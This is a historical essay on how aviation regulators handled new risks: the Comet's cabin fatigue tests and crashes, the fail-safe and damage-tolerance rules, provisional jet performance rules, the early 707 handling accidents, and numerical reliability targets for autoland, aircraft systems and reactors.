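De Havilland estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, less than half the alloy's strength of about 65,000. The estimate was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company did not think anyone could calculate the peak stress reliably, and preferred testing.

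### The 1953 fatigue test

Between 1949 and 1951 designers learned that rough air could wear out an airliner's wings, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing for this. The idea that cabins might need similar tests came up only in mid-1952, through work on Royal Air Force transports. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that makers pressurise a cabin 15,000 times to slightly more than its working pressure (P).

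Comets had been carrying passengers for a year by then, though none had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. In July de Havilland took the front section from its earlier tests and began another series of about 16,000 pressurisations to P. By September the skin had cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 cycles in all. The company wanted its aircraft to last about 10,000 flights, so the result seemed to leave an ample margin.

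But de Havilland had taken this section to 2 P twice, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Each later pressurisation had to overcome this compression before it could put the corners in tension, so the peak stress was lower than in a new cabin. Comets in airline service never went above 1⅓ P and had much less of this protection.

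The company's extra caution about bursting had therefore made its evidence about fatigue unreliable. Its chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, knew that overloading a test piece might lengthen its life, but he thought 18,000 cycles gave an ample margin for that effect.

### Elba, Naples and the water tank

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up at about 27,000 feet near the island of Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board considered fire the most likely cause and ordered dozens of inspections and changes. The only recommendation specifically about fatigue concerned the wing, because de Havilland thought its 18,000 pressure cycles in testing had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, wrote that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination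 has suggested" as a likely cause. BOAC resumed Comet flights on 23 March.

Sixteen days later a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21 people. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, its main aviation research centre, to find the cause.

The director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin. His staff put the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a large tank, with the wings sticking out through the sides. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would be mild and the engineers could see where it began. A cabin filled with air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the team could reproduce a three-hour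 flight in five minutes.

G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test. After 1,830 more in the tank, the cabin split open from the corner of an escape-hatch window near the front.

| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure | Pressurisations at failure | Where it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2 P | about 18,000 | Corner of a window |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ P | 3,060 | Corner of an escape-hatch window |
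| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1⅓ P | 1,290 | Probably a bolt hole by an aerial window in the roof |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1⅓ P | 900 | Unknown |

Hall's team then fixed strain gauges near the window corners. They estimated the peak stress there at about 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight, two-thirds of the metal's strength. De Havilland doubted this at first, because its own test to twice the working pressure (2 P) would then have produced a stress of 86,000, enough to break the skin. The inquiry's technical advisers answered that the metal would have stretched before it reached such a stress. The stretching also helped to explain why the overloaded section had lasted so long. The stiff bulkhead with which the company had closed the end of the section may also have played a part, because it was close to the windows and changed the stresses there.

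Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced. If a Comet cabin typically lasted 3,000 flights, he thought it unlikely that two would fail at around 1,000. Farnborough replied that when stress is high, the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine or more, and the lives of these three cabins differed by a factor of little more than three.

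By that standard, de Havilland should have interpreted its test result more cautiously. If the test section had been nine times as durable as the weakest Comet, that Comet would have lasted only 2,000 flights. Both aircraft failed well before 2,000 flights, so allowing for this variation would not have been enough.

The wreckage provided better evidence than the statistics. The Royal Navy and Italian fishermen recovered about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft by weight. One piece of the roof held the two windows over the radio direction-finding aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside one of them. Scratches and paint on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. The first fracture at Elba was in the roof, not at the square passenger windows that popular accounts usually blame. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover, and the inquiry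 concluded only that the same explanation appeared to fit.

### Whether anyone had been careless

Lord Cohen, a senior judge, led the public inquiry with three technical advisers. They found nobody negligent. In their view, de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for its time, and nobody could fairly blame it for thinking that a strength test would also cover fatigue. They thought Harper's confidence in the 1953 test was reasonable too. The Comets had resumed flying after two official boards advised the minister to allow it, and authorities did not normally ground every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident.

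The finding on the original design seems fair, because the company had exceeded every specific requirement and the regulator shared its mistaken belief. The finding on the 1953 test is more generous. Harper knew of an effect that could make the result misleading, and the company could have checked for it by testing a cabin that had not been overloaded. But this would have taken time and another large piece of airframe, and no rule required it.

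The inquiry did not blame the maker, which makes the case more worrying for anyone who regulates by margin. A capable company and its regulator took the known dangers seriously and still approved a cabin that failed after about a tenth of its intended life. The bursting margin gave some protection against fatigue, because a stronger skin has a lower average stress, but nobody could tell from the margin how many flights it would add to the cabin's life. Before relying on margins, a regulator has to list the ways a structure can fail and ask for separate evidence about each one.

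After the Comet inquiry, Britain's Air Registration Board decided to require at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a British rule of July 1956 specified that the fatigue test use a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. De Havilland thickened the Comet's skin and redesigned its windows. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows that in tests of a later version with rounded windows, cracks started at rivet holes instead. Fixing the weakest spot had not stopped cracks from starting elsewhere, so engineers still needed to know how long the whole cabin would last.

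### The American rule of 1956

The United States let aircraft makers choose between two ways of guarding against fatigue. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Civil Air Regulations Amendment 4b-2* (1956), which took effect on 13 March, added a section on fatigue that covered pressurised cabins as well as wings and tails. A maker could show by analysis or tests that a part would withstand the repeated loads expected in service. Engineers call this approach safe life, and the Comet is an example. Alternatively, the maker could show that the structure was fail-safe, meaning that it would still carry reasonable loads after one main part had broken.

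Under the fail-safe option, the structure remaining after a part broke had to carry 80 percent of the limit load, plus 15 percent of that for the jolt of the break. That comes to 92 percent of the limit load, compared with 150 percent for an undamaged aircraft. The rule allowed a lower margin because the aircraft would fly in this condition only until someone found the damage.

The fail-safe option appealed strongly to people without a service record, because the designer did not have to predict when a crack would start. As with the single-failure criterion for reactors, the designer assumed a failure and examined what was left. The option also allowed for the large variation between cabins, which had made the Comet tests so hard to interpret.

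Boeing designed the 707 as a fail-safe aircraft. If one part broke, others would take over its load, and the structure included features to stop or divert cracks. In the fuselage, metal straps attached to the skin provided much of this protection. A crack running along the cabin would turn when it reached a strap, opening a flap of skin that let the air out before the crack could run further. Boeing tested this by driving steel blades through the skin of pressurised fuselage sections. The design directly addressed the kind of rupture that destroyed the Comets, and it did not depend on predicting where a crack would begin.

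The 1956 rule's weakness was that it set no deadline for finding the broken part. It also did not require fatigue tests of a structure that the maker had declared fail-safe.

### Lusaka

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter belonging to the British company Dan-Air lost its right tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather. It dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people aboard. The aircraft was the first of the larger 707-300 series to be built and had flown 47,621 hours.

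The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the accident to changes in the tail. In earlier 707s, two metal beams, called chords, ran along the top and bottom of the tailplane's rear spar. Boeing had shown by testing that this tailplane could survive the failure of the upper chord. The 707-300 needed a larger tailplane, so Boeing added a third chord between the other two. It calculated that the lower two chords would carry the load if the top attachment failed, but it did not repeat the test because it considered the designs similar enough.

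Flight tests then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, and Boeing replaced part of its upper aluminium skin with stainless steel. The steel was much stiffer, so it put more load through the fasteners into the top chord. A fatigue crack started at the eleventh fastener hole, about 14 inches from the attachment. Boeing had not analysed a failure there. The change of skin, made to reduce twisting, had shortened the tailplane's fatigue life. On the Comet, de Havilland's test against bursting had similarly hidden a problem with the cabin's fatigue life.

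After the accident, engineers cut the top chord of another 707-300 tailplane and loaded it. The rest of the spar broke at about the load they estimated for the Dan-Air aircraft's approach, and pulling the nose up for landing could raise that load by 20 percent. The tailplane was therefore not fail-safe. Inspectors found cracks in 38 of the 521 aircraft of the series then in service.

The Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* (2022) confirms that nobody had tested the 707-300 tailplane for fatigue before certification, and that neither British nor American rules required such a test. The scheduled inspections would probably have caught a completely broken chord but were not good enough to catch a partly cracked one. That would have been acceptable if the tailplane could have flown on safely with a broken chord, but it could not, so inspectors needed to find the crack before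 the chord broke.

### Damage tolerance

American regulators were already discussing an alternative to the fail-safe rule, and the accident helped persuade them to adopt it. From 1 December 1978, the FAA required makers of new designs to evaluate damage tolerance wherever practical. They had to identify where damage was likely, calculate how it would grow, and schedule inspections to find it before the structure became too weak.

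Engineers usually calculate crack growth with an equation that Paul Paris and his colleagues developed in the early 1960s. For a crack of length a, in a simple case, the growth per flight is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\left(\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}\right)^{m}$$

Here Δσ is the change in stress during each flight, and C and m come from tests of the metal. If m is 4, which is typical of many alloys, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the crack's length. A crack then takes longer to grow from one millimetre to two than from two millimetres to any larger size. An inspection method that can find one-millimetre cracks therefore gives the airline at least twice as many flights in which to act as one that can find only two-millimetre cracks.

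According to the investigators' reconstruction, the Lusaka crack took about 7,200 flights to break the chord, and for about 3,500 of those it was growing across a surface that an inspector could reach. After the accident, the FAA ordered repeat inspections of the 707-300 every 375 flights, which would have given inspectors about nine chances to find such a crack. Even if each inspection had only a 50% chance of finding it, all nine would miss it about once in 500 times. The chance of missing it would be higher if something made the crack hard to see at every inspection.

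This approach corrects the main fault of the fail-safe rule because it makes finding the damage part of the design. But it requires the designer to know more about the loads, the metal and the reliability of the inspections, and to choose the right places to study. Many small cracks can also weaken neighbouring parts at the same time. In 1988, cracks along a joint in an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 let a large piece of the upper fuselage tear away in flight, despite a fail-safe design meant to contain such a tear.

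The 1978 rule lets designers use the service history of similar aircraft, as long as they allow for differences in how airlines operate them. Boeing had such a history for the 707-300 tailplane. Mechanics had replaced several fasteners near the crack on the Dan-Air aircraft, and the skin around the corresponding fasteners was deforming on many other aircraft. According to the FAA, Boeing never identified these problems as a possible warning sign.

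## Provisional performance rules and flight testing for the first US jets

American rules on structural strength covered both jets and propeller aircraft. The rules on take-off, climb and landing were harder to apply to jets, because the government had written them for aircraft with piston engines. In July 1957, when those rules were almost twelve years old and no American airline had yet flown a jet, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1957), known as SR-422, replaced them for every turbine aircraft still awaiting approval.

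The Board used a special regulation because an ordinary amendment would not have bound the many makers that had already applied for type certificates. A maker had to meet the code in force on the day it applied.

The Board expected to improve the provisional performance rules because of the "present limited operating experience" with turbine airliners, and it promised to consider changes without delay. It would put the rules into the permanent code only after they were "reasonably verified by practical application". It thought the code suited jets "with but one exception", performance. But the first serious trouble with the 707 came from its handling, which the Board had thought the code already covered adequately.

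### What SR-422 required

Jet engines lose thrust in hot air. The old code set minimum rates of climb at a standard temperature, on the assumption that an aircraft that met them would still climb well enough on a warmer day. Under SR-422, an aircraft had to meet the minimums at the actual temperature, so airlines had to reduce its load on hot days. In exchange, the Board lowered the minimums, which allowed heavier loads on cold days.

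The Board also began to express climb as a gradient, the height gained divided by the distance flown. The old code used feet per minute, which is a poor guide to whether an aircraft will clear a hill. A climb of 500 feet a minute is a gradient of about 5 percent at 100 knots but only 3.3 percent at 150.

The main test was a take-off with one engine failed. The manufacturer chose a decision speed, and the runway had to be long enough for the pilot either to stop or to continue and reach a height of 35 feet if an engine failed at that speed. Once the wheels were up, a four-engine aircraft had to climb at a gradient of 3 percent and a two-engine aircraft at 2.5 percent. The manufacturer wrote the procedures, and officials had to find that "crews of average skill" could follow them consistently, with normal delays.

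The Board had no comparable method for landings and kept an older kind of rule, which required the aircraft to be able to stop within 60 percent of the runway. That one large margin covered heat and all other factors. The Board admitted that long studies had not yet produced anything better.

### A take-off in numbers

Suppose that a four-engine jet weighs 250,000 pounds, about as much as an early 707, and loses an engine at the decision speed. The other three engines give 32,500 pounds of thrust, and drag is a tenth of the weight. (These figures are illustrative.) With T for thrust, D for drag and W for weight, the gradient is roughly

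$$\gamma \approx \frac{T-D}{W} = \frac{32{,}500 - 25{,}000}{250{,}000} = 3.0\%$$

which just meets the minimum. The aircraft crosses the end of the runway at 35 feet, and a hill stands 10,000 feet further on. Ignoring the slower climb while the wheels come up, the aircraft is 335 feet high when it gets there. At a distance of x feet from the runway, SR-422 required it to clear any obstacle by

$$35 + 0.01x$$

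feet, or 135 feet in this case. The hill can therefore be up to 200 feet high.

If the hill is 250 feet high, the aircraft needs a gradient of 3.5 percent, so it has to take off about 9,000 pounds lighter, leaving behind about 45 passengers and their luggage. If a hot day reduces thrust by a tenth, the gradient falls from 3.0 to 1.7 percent, and the airline has to remove 25,000 pounds to get back to the minimum.

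### Two revisions in two years

The Board revised the rules less than a year later, in the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Turbine-Powered Transport Category Airplanes of Current Design* (1958), or SR-422A. The Federal Aviation Agency, which had by then taken over the Board's rule-making, issued SR-422B in July 1959. The main changes were:

| | SR-422 (1957) | SR-422A (1958) | SR-422B (1959) |
|---|---|---|---|
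| Take-off distance | Distance with one engine failed | The longer of that and 1.15 times the normal distance | As in 1958 |
| Speed for raising the nose | No separate limit | At least 95 percent of the minimum safe climbing speed, and 10 percent above a speed with no dangerous behaviour | Based on the slowest speed at which the aircraft can safely leave the ground |
| Ground beyond the runway | No specific rule | Clear ground that the aircraft may climb over | Also surfaces on which it may stop |
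| Climb with one engine failed, wheels up (two / four engines) | 2.5% / 3.0% | 2.5% / 3.0% | 2.4% / 3.0% |

The 15 percent margin allowed for ordinary take-offs that went slightly wrong, which the engine-failure requirement did not reliably cover. A four-engine aircraft loses only a quarter of its thrust when one engine fails, so a failure late in the take-off run may make the total distance little longer than normal. A runway just long enough for that emergency could therefore leave very little room for error in an ordinary take-off.

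The change to the nose-raising speed dealt with a danger that is worse in jets. If the pilot lifts the nose too early or too far, drag can prevent the aircraft from gaining enough speed to climb. Two Comets had crashed this way in 1952 and 1953. Under the 1957 wording, pilots had to accelerate "on or near the ground" to the safe climbing speed, which people interpreted differently. By 1959 officials had found from certifying aircraft that a limit based on stalling speed could penalise designs with good handling. They based the limit on the minimum unstick speed instead, the slowest speed at which an aircraft can leave the ground and safely continue. Makers could calculate this speed from flight data but had to check it with real take-offs.

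The Civil Aeronautics Board eased some of the rules. In 1958 it cut the climb gradient required of a jet after an abandoned landing from 4 to 3.2 percent, but it also made the test more realistic. Because jet engines respond slowly, the manufacturer could count only the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moved the throttles from idle. The industry also pressed for smaller margins in several of the new take-off rules "pending further experience", but the Board refused to reduce them until experience showed that they were "in fact overly conservative".

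Provisional rules suited take-off performance because test pilots could repeatedly shut down an engine during take-off and measure the result, whereas nobody could test a large power reactor by breaking its main pipe. Mistakes in the rules were also fairly easy to correct, since a stricter take-off rule usually meant a lower weight in the flight manual. A stricter containment rule for reactors could mean rebuilding a power station.

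But neither revision automatically applied to aircraft that already had certificates. The first 707 was certificated in September 1958, days before SR-422A became compulsory. By the end of 1959, some British observers doubted that the take-off rules the 707 had met were strict enough. Officials planned one change for all the jets, including those already approved, that would have made them keep further to the side of obstacles after take-off.

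After two quick revisions, the rules remained provisional until February 1965, when they entered the permanent code, Part 25, more than six years after American jets began carrying passengers. In December 1962 officials had to amend SR-422B because it gave figures for two and four engines but not for three, and Boeing was about to fly the three-engine 727.

### Flying before the certificate

Airlines wanted to use their jets before the makers had finished certification. They had ordered several hundred turbine airliners for nearly $2 billion, and their crews had no experience with them. In June 1958 the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Provisional Certification and Operation of Multi Engine Turbine-Powered Transport Airplanes* (1958) created a temporary certificate for training and simulated airline service.

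Before receiving a provisional certificate, the maker had to fly the type for at least 100 hours, including every manoeuvre in the official flight tests, and write a provisional manual with extra restrictions wherever a limit was still unknown. The certificate lasted up to six months. Airlines needed approved procedures for runways where aircraft would take off or approach over populated areas, and the words "provisional airworthiness" had to appear beside each door.

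The pilots' union wanted more than 100 hours. The Civil Aeronautics Board agreed that more might be desirable, but thought 100 was enough for this kind of flying. By the 3/n rule, 100 hours without a disaster could not rule out a rate of one every 33 hours. The public's main protection was that the airline could not carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. Airlines asked to carry cargo and mail, and the Board said it would consider this later if they could show that it would improve safety and was not just a way to earn money.

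A short trial period gave crews little experience with the new jets. In August 1959 an American Airlines 707 crashed on Long Island during training, killing all five people aboard. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the captain had 210 hours on the 707 and the co-pilot had nine. Together they had flown more than 40,000 hours, almost all in other aircraft.

### The 707's tail

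This was one of three training accidents in 1959 that pointed to the same weakness. In February, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 707-121 N709PA*, a Pan American crew over France was practising control with only two engines when the aircraft spun to the right. The crew recovered and landed safely in London, but one engine had torn off. The Long Island aircraft yawed, its nose swinging to the right, and then stalled.

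When both engines on one side fail, the other two push the nose towards the failed engines, and the pilot has to hold it straight with the rudder, which is weakest at low speed. Swept wings make the problem worse because, when the aircraft slips sideways, the leading wing produces more lift and the aircraft rolls. On early 707s, the pilot moved the rudder through a small tab on its trailing edge, and hydraulic power helped only with large movements. Sideslip made the tab less effective.

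Swept wings also encourage Dutch roll, in which the aircraft rocks its wings while swinging from side to side. On 19 October a Boeing instructor was demonstrating this to a captain from the airline Braniff, on a flight that two Boeing flight-test specialists recount in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Dutch Rolls*. Boeing limited the bank to 25 degrees, but the instructor started rolls of more than 45. The Braniff captain mistimed his recovery, and the violent reversal that followed tore off three of the four engines and set a wing on fire. The four men who stayed in the cockpit died, and the four who had moved to the back survived.

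The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 707-227 near Arlington* lists the official cause as an improper recovery from a roll that had exceeded the company's limits. That finding is accurate, but it leaves open how much skill an ordinary airline pilot should need.

David Davies, the chief test pilot of Britain's Air Registration Board, flew the version of the 707 that BOAC had ordered and thought it was too demanding to fly. Early in 1960 the board withheld its approval. Boeing made the fin 35 inches taller, added a small fin under the tail and powered the rudder hydraulically throughout its travel. BOAC received its first aircraft that spring, later than planned.

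Flight International's obituary of Davies credits him with persuading Boeing to enlarge the fin and power the rudder. Boeing probably needed less persuading than that, because its own test pilot had noticed a tendency to Dutch roll on the prototype's second flight, and by early 1960 the company was already testing similar changes on other 707s. But Davies could delay a delivery, which gave Boeing a reason to finish the work at once instead of relying on better training.

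American officials had responded to the Long Island crash by allowing crews to practise this kind of engine failure only at high altitude. This made training safer, but it did not protect an airliner that actually lost two engines near the ground. The British view, which was better for passengers, was that if a pilot could in principle recover from a failure, the maker had to demonstrate the recovery and pilots had to learn it.

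According to the Flight Test Safety Committee speakers, the American code had no specific requirement on Dutch roll until the late 1970s. Before then, it required aircraft to damp out quick oscillations, and much depended on the judgment of individual test pilots.

A regulator giving a second opinion can also be open to pressure. Hansard (1965) records that the British board was concerned about how a later 707, a freighter for BOAC, behaved when it stalled. The minister said the two freighters would get a limited certificate that only allowed them to be flown from Seattle to England for final changes. In Hansard (1966), one member of Parliament alleged that the board had first refused a full certificate and then changed its mind after telephoning its members. The minister answered that Boeing had corrected the unacceptable features and that the freighter was "practically identical" to a version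 that had flown for years. Boeing had used much the same argument to skip a test of the tailplane that later failed at Lusaka.

### Rules written for one aircraft

A regulator can write a special condition, an extra requirement for one design, to deal with an unfamiliar feature. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept this power in SR-422 in case its new rules missed something. Around 1960 the British board applied 17 special conditions to American jets and another five, including one on take-off performance, to all American aircraft. Boeing spent a long time on test runs at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a wooden skid under the tail, to show that the 707 could not raise its nose far enough on the ground to stall.

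The FAA later approved many early small business jets likewise, through special conditions, because its code for small aircraft then had few rules for jets. In *Special Conditions* (1999), the FAA found that this code did not adequately cover features of the Raytheon 390, a jet with six passenger seats, such as its swept wings and rear engines. It published a proposal, answered comments and then made the conditions part of the basis for the jet's type certificate.

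Many of the conditions came from the code for large airliners, including performance rules that went back to SR-422. Others were more specific, such as one requiring Raytheon to find out whether rain or dead insects on the very smooth wings would make the aircraft fly worse. One commenter wanted take-off distances to allow for worn brakes, as they did for large jets. The FAA declined because worn brakes had not caused a safety problem in similar small jets already in service.

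A special condition works only if officials recognise what is new and the maker can produce good evidence about it. In 2007 the FAA wrote one for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, batteries on two aircraft overheated within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the 787 in the United States for about three months. The FAA had identified the right hazard, but Boeing's estimate of its frequency was far too low.

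Regulators are now using the method for electric aircraft. In February 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approved Safran's ENGINeUS 100, its first certificate for a new-generation electric motor, under a special condition for electric and hybrid propulsion. The agency has also written a special condition for small aircraft that take off vertically, a category that includes most electric air taxis. The FAA goes further with air taxis, treating each one as a special class of aircraft and assembling a complete set of requirements for it from existing and new rules.

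### Concorde and the long way into service

Concorde was too different from other airliners to be covered by a few extra conditions. It cruised at twice the speed of sound, and friction with the air heated its skin to more than 100°C. Britain and France wrote separate airworthiness standards for supersonic transports while developing Concorde.

Test pilots increased Concorde's speed gradually. It first flew in March 1969, passed the speed of sound that October and reached twice that speed in November 1970. Engineers at Farnborough, where a Comet had earlier been tested in a water tank, repeatedly heated and cooled a complete Concorde airframe while applying the loads it would bear in flight. Concorde received its French and British certificates late in 1975, after more than 5,000 hours of test flying. That was still far too little to show how rare a disaster would be. The first production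 707 had needed only about nine months from first flight to certificate, although a prototype had been flying since 1954.

Before it carried paying passengers, Concorde also made endurance flights over airline routes. Route proving, as this is called, tests things that a maker's test flights may miss, such as refuelling, maintenance away from home, and delays in crowded airspace. Route proving could be very brief. According to Key.Aero's *BOAC Comet*, one of BOAC's redesigned Comets first flew in July 1958. By early October BOAC had trained its crews, made proving flights and opened the first transatlantic jet service. Today an American airline must fly at least 100 hours of proving tests with a type that no airline has used before.

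Regulators can also relax limits after aircraft enter service. From 1953, American rules generally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 for aircraft and airlines with a good enough record of engine reliability. The 180-minute standard was about one in-flight engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, a rate airlines could by then measure from service.

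## Setting numerical safety targets without failure statistics

Airlines could measure the rate of engine shutdowns because engines fail fairly often. Fatal failures are much rarer, and in the 1960s regulators began to set limits on them that nobody could check from experience.

### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose that a landing system has the same small chance p of causing a fatal accident on every landing. The chance of n landings in a row without an accident is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest value of p that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

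$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the 3/n rule, n landings without a fatal accident show with 95% confidence that the probability of a fatal accident per landing is below about 3/n. To show that this probability is below one in 10 million, an airline would need about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, or about 47 million if one of them ended in a fatal accident. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so an airline that modified its autopilot after 20 million landings would strictly have to start counting again.

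### Landing in fog

Fog often closed London's airports in the 1950s, and British European Airways (BEA) wanted airliners that could land without the pilot seeing the runway. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group, had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958 (Easson, 2011, *The development of Automatic Landing*). Even if none of 2,000 landings had failed, that record could not rule out a rate of one fatal failure in every 700 landings.

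The Air Registration Board nevertheless set a target of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings (Lumsden, *Autoland Development for the VC10*). Ordinary landings at the time led to roughly one fatal accident per million, so automatic landing that met the target would add little to the existing risk. Howard co-wrote a paper on the necessary reliability for one of the Board's committees in March 1960 (cited in Howard, 1992, *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*). The Board issued working requirements in 1961, but they were still technical notes and drafts in 1968. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, attributed this to the Board's reluctance to invent arbitrary rules for something so new.

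Makers could not test a whole system for 30 million landings, but they could measure how often its parts failed and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose, for illustration, that an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, and that a failure is fatal only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. It will fail in those 30 seconds once in 120,000 landings, which is far too often. If a second autopilot can take over, and the two fail independently, both will fail in those 30 seconds only once in about 14 billion landings.

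That second figure is implausibly low. If just 1 percent of failures have a cause that stops both autopilots, the rate rises to one in 12 million, barely within the target. At 2 percent, the system misses the target. Meeting the Board's target therefore depended much more on how well the makers had separated the autopilots than on the quality of each one.

BEA's new jet, the Trident, had three autopilot channels with no common parts, so that two could outvote and disconnect a faulty third. BOAC's Vickers VC10 had two autopilots, each with its own monitor and power supply. If the monitor found a fault in the first, the second took over. In practice, Lumsden writes, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect as well, so one failure could lead to the other even though the circuits were separate.

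The makers also had to show that a fault-free system would land the aircraft in the right place. The first phase of VC10 trials included over 150 automatic touchdowns, enough to measure the usual scatter but not the rare extremes. If touchdown points follow a bell curve, an aircraft will land more than 5.2 standard deviations too far down the runway about once in ten million landings. A few hundred landings give a good estimate of the standard deviation, but almost no evidence of whether touchdown points still follow the curve that far out.

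Simulation could cover many more combinations of wind and radio noise than test flights could. In 1968 and 1969 the VC10's makers measured how the real aircraft's controls responded in a hangar, put the results into a simulator and used test flights mainly to check its predictions. They had to improve their models of turbulence and of the radio beam before the predictions matched the flights well. Flying had already shown that individual aircraft differed more than the landing computer allowed for, which made the third aircraft they tested float too far down the runway.

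### Lower limits, one step at a time

The Board did not have to accept all this evidence at once, because it could limit the weather in which autopilot landings were allowed. A pilot who can see the runway can take over from a faulty autopilot, so a failure that might kill everyone in fog will usually do no harm on a clear day, and the airline can still record the failure.

On 3 June 1965 the Board approved the Trident for "autoflare", in which the autopilot raised the nose for touchdown while the pilot kept the aircraft straight. A week later, eighty passengers flying into Heathrow became the first to land this way on a scheduled flight, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal. In 1968 the Trident was approved for Category II weather, in which pilots can descend to about 100 feet before they must see the runway. Approvals for the thicker fog of Categories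 IIIA and IIIB followed in 1972 and 1975. Ferrier (2024) writes in *Blind Faith* that approval came in steps because airlines would not have waited for approval all the way to touchdown.

By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even if none had been fatal, that many landings could establish only that the risk of a fatal accident was below about 1 in 17,000 per landing, which is about 600 times the target. The record could, however, be used to measure how often the equipment disconnected or landed badly, and to check the makers' calculations for these more common events.

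The VC10 failed this kind of check. It was approved for Category II in 1969, but its monitors kept disconnecting autopilots that had no serious fault. These disconnections were dangerous in thick fog, though only a nuisance in clear weather. They never became rare enough for Category III, and it took too long to find out whether each repair had worked. British Airways, which had absorbed BOAC, gave up the effort in 1973. Money was also a factor, since BOAC's routes had much less fog than BEA's.

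### One in a billion

British officials extended the numerical approach to all of Concorde's systems. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) reconstructs how they reached the figure that aviation still uses:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. The officials roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause less than one in ten million hours.
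3. Checking that the chances of all the separate hazards added up to less than this proved impractical. The officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 system failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share.

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

This method divides up a tolerable risk, and none of its inputs is precise. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from about four accidents per million hours instead of one, and gets the same answer by requiring a lower accident rate for new aircraft. The figure of one hundred failure conditions was also an assumption. An aircraft with 300 of them, all just within the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

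No manufacturer can demonstrate the target failure rate by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for a thousand years without the failure to demonstrate it. When the FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, it asked manufacturers for analysis, backed where necessary by tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator.

The FAA also limits how far manufacturers can rely on calculated probabilities. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks it is, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. For some equipment, the agency does not use probabilities. It found that evacuations vary too much to estimate how often escape equipment will be needed and fail, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

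### Canada's targets and Farmer's curve

Canadian reactor engineers began setting reliability targets after the NRX accident, in which a series of separate faults had coincided. By the early 1960s George Laurence, who led the country's reactor safety committee, wanted less than one disastrous accident in 100,000 reactor-years. He divided the plant into the equipment that ran it, the devices that shut it down, and the containment. If the first failed seriously once in ten years, and each of the others failed once in every 100 times it was needed, the result would be

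$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}\ \text{per year}$$

Nobody could observe the overall accident rate, but a utility could check the failure rates used to calculate it. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure show that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100 attempts, and a utility testing weekly would complete them in about six years. Canada later tightened its target, allowing safety systems to be out of action for no more than a thousandth of the time. An operator could meet this partly by testing more often. A device that breaks once in ten years and is tested every week stays broken for half a week on average before a test reveals the fault, so it is out of action for about a thousandth of the time.

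This was the best of the early schemes for a regulator without failure statistics, because operating experience could disprove most of its numbers. Its weak point was the multiplication, which is valid only if the three parts fail independently, so Canadian regulators insisted on keeping them physically separate.

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected to judging reactors by a short list of chosen accidents. Wellock describes how in 1967 he proposed considering a whole range of accidents and plotting each one's frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Designs with accidents above a limit line would need changes. On the main part of Farmer's line, the permitted frequency f falls with the size of the release R like this:

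$$f \propto R^{-1.5}$$

On Farmer's line, a release ten times as large has to be about 32 times as rare. If he had cared only about the average amount released per year, ten times as rare would have been enough. He made the line steeper because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

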